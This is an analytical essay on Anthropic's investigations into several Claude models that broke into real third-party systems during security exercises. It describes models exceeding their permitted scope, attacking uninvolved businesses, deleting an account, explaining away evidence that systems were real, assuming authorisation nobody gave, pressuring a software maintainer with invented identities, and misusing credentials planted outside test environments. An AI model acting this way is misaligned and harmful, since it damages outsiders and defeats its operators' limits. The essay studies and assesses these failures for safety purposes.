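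In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because this model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own. But in replays from the point where the model had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The July report may therefore have given the model credit for resultant luck.

It is unclear how long the model would otherwise have continued. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would have had about a 68% chance of stopping within another 200 actions (1 − 0.945²⁰). If its decisions were closely correlated, as Anthropic thinks possible, it might have continued indefinitely.

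Evidence did influence this model. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the real company's details with obviously fake ones, and it always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. That statement, however, gave the model the conclusion it would otherwise have had to reach itself.

When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, the model gave up in every run within four turns of discovering that its target was down. Without that option, and with unmistakable evidence that the systems it had found were real, it left them alone but always looked for other targets that might be simulated. An agent that keeps searching like this is likely to mistake a real system for a simulated one eventually.

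### The model that assumed permission

Ignorance of the facts is not an excuse for Opus 4.7. When asked at various points whether its target was a real operating company, it answered yes 89% of the time. But it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there. It reasoned that the company was probably taking part in the exercise, because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network.

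That is a mistake about permission. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5% of runs. When the researchers asked exactly who had authorised it, the model conceded every time that nobody had. It could easily have asked itself the same question.

The researchers then changed the evidence the model saw. In the unedited version, Opus 4.7 took some action against the company in about 69% of runs, and in 21% it went beyond reading data by altering it, scanning the system or trying to get past its access controls. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the model already thought the business was real. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the rate of action to about 23%, nearly all of it reading, and a direct note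 from the operator cut it to zero.

These results support the view that Opus 4.7 sincerely assumed it had permission, but they don't make that assumption safe to act on. When asked to divide its confidence between explanations, the model on average gave 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to it. So by its own estimate there was a one in four chance that it was attacking an uninvolved business, and in one run it deleted a user account.

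In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in among transcripts its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command didn't work. It then got into a third party's machine, apparently thinking the machine was part of the exercise. Only about 1% of its reasoning steps raised the possibility that it wasn't. Anthropic is less concerned about this case, largely because the model tried to stop, but has also studied it less closely.

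### How reliable are the experiments?

Anthropic investigated its own products. Its harsher verdict on Mythos 5 is not an obvious piece of self-promotion, but its finding that newer models behave better is the kind of claim a company likes to make, and needs checking from outside. It has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an initial eight weeks with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published findings on the Claude break-ins by early November. Its report that month on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is a separate piece of work, as The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

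Language models did much of the grading, and the researchers couldn't check every result by hand. They trust comparisons between conditions more than single percentages, because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions. This reasoning applies to the experiments with certificates and access notices. It applies less to the comparison of 79% with 1%, because one figure comes from answers to a direct question and the other from a grader's reading of unprompted reasoning.

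The resampled runs also began partway through trajectories that the models had already taken in a bad direction, and in the longer ones another Claude model made up the responses from the outside world. They show what the models tend to do from that point, but give little evidence of how often they would get there. The original search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and it found six that ended in a break-in. These figures don't give a meaningful failure rate, because most of those runs probably never combined an open connection with a task that had no proper solution.

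The evidence from inside the models is weaker still. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a written description. Of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, 44 (19%) had descriptions containing a sign that the environment was real. These descriptions can contain made-up details. Some described the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic points out that this would also fit a model writing out a sincere argument for continuing.

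Applying the belief-relative standard requires deciding what it means for a model to hold a belief, which Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about. Mythos 5's reasoning contained one account, its private notes another, and its internal activity possibly a third, and it is not obvious which a reviewer should use. The evidence-relative standard avoids this problem because the trajectory records what the model saw.

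### The verdicts compared

The readings in this table are the author's, not Anthropic's. They concern the models' actions, and leave aside what Anthropic and Irregular did.

| Model | Actual-outcome | Expected-outcome, by its beliefs | Expected-outcome, by its evidence | Reasonable-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Fault | Fault, unless it was almost certain of the simulation | Fault | Fault: it ran no proper test and explained away the signs |
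| Research model | Fault, though it stopped | No fault while it believed in the replica | Probably fault | Fault: it ran tests but misread them |
| Opus 4.7 | Fault | Fault, on the odds it gave | Fault | Fault: it never asked who had given permission |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Fault | No fault, if its answers were sincere | Probably fault | Fault, though it tried to stop |

The July verdict is easiest to defend in the belief column, but even there it holds for only two of the four models, and Anthropic had not yet discovered one of those two.

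The actual-outcome column lists "fault" throughout, but for a poor reason. If someone had closed the connection properly, the same reasoning and commands would have harmed nobody, and all four models would have passed. Ranking the cases by results also gives a different order. In July, Anthropic thought the Opus 4.7 break-in had the most serious impact. In September it was most concerned about Mythos 5. Anthropic believes that model's package reached only security firms that install new software to inspect it, but an ordinary company could have installed it in the same hour.

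Still, a fault in the action doesn't prove misalignment. Mythos 5 was able to recognise the real internet, since fresh copies of it did. It either gave too little weight to the people it might harm or kept going out of momentum despite the risk to them, and Anthropic's experiments don't fully separate these explanations. The difference probably doesn't matter under a definition of misalignment based on propensities, like the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the tendency appeared repeatedly in the replays. The case is less clear under a definition based on intentions, like Christiano's. Mythos 5 was trying to win the exercise its operator had set, but the operator plainly didn't want it to win by harming strangers, and the model had written as much itself.

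Of the three models Anthropic studied closely, the research model has the best case for being called merely mistaken. It investigated, gave up when its instructions allowed it to, and always acknowledged at least some bias when asked about its reasoning afterwards. But it consistently misread the results in favour of carrying on. If it had simply been bad at reading evidence, its errors should have gone in both directions.

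### How did other models behave in the same position?

Anthropic put nine models, including the three originals, at the decision points in these trajectories and sampled their next move. In the Mythos 5 trajectory, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always held back. Opus 4.7 also had the lowest rate in its own trajectory, about 17%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.1. Both therefore fall short when the standard is how other AI systems behave. Newer models weren't always more careful. In the research model's trajectory, the research model and the newer Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time.

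One reason for caution is that the other models were reading a history they had not written, and a model may be more likely to abandon another model's plan than its own.

Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises that models started from scratch and could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so real rates are probably lower. In every harmful run the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, which makes the result hard to interpret. A model hurts nobody by acting harmfully in a simulation it has correctly identified, but Mythos 5 had shown that it couldn't be trusted to tell simulations from real systems.

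A different break-in attempt suggests that false information was only part of the problem. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute found the model continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This is worse than the earlier case, in which an unambiguous statement ended the original plan. In replays from one point in the July run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

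More recent tests suggest improvement. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes how Anthropic deliberately left flaws in its test environments and placed useful logins and files outside them. Mythos 5 misused this material in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the four latest models in between 0.6% and 1.6%. But the latest models also wrote that they might be in a test in 43 to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29 to 36% for the two older ones. The researchers don't know whether misuse fell because of training or because the models suspected a test.

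### The people who set up the exercises

The companies can be at fault even if the models were misaligned. Anthropic acknowledged in July that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented the break-ins, and that clear limits in the instructions probably would have. Both precautions take little effort compared with the harm that a model built to break into computers can do, so leaving them out would be hard to justify under the Hand formula. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said many security experts would regard the lapse as "sloppy". He told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson (*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*) that an ordinary security company could face lawsuits for similar mistakes.

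Some critics blamed only the set-up. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, called it "a clear design fault" in ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*, because models can reach the outside world only if people give them the access or tools. That is a good argument for better containment, but it doesn't explain why some models held back at the same decision points where others attacked.

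Anthropic also now regrets a training choice it made for Mythos 5. It had prepared some tasks with no legitimate solution, in which a model earned its reward only by accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, by an amount within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version, which employees had found much more usable. In a later experiment, training with a wider set of such tasks lowered the model's average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10.

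Anthropic calls leaving the tasks out a mistake that stemmed from imperfect information. The same three standards apply to that decision. It turned out badly, but it is less certain that it was a bad decision given what was known at the time, since the measured difference was small and some evidence suggested that the tasks made models lazy. A reasonable developer might still have run the later experiment before the release rather than after it, given how much harm this particular model could do.

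Anthropic has since changed its advice and now asks testers to tell a model "You should not access the internet", not that it has no access. If somebody misconfigures the network, the older wording becomes false and gives the model a reason to distrust what it sees. The new instruction applies whether the network is open or closed, so the model can follow it without first working out what is real. In the project that Clubic describes, giving models a description of the test environment and six explicit rules made them leave the environment 68 to 96% less often, although Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter of scenarios.
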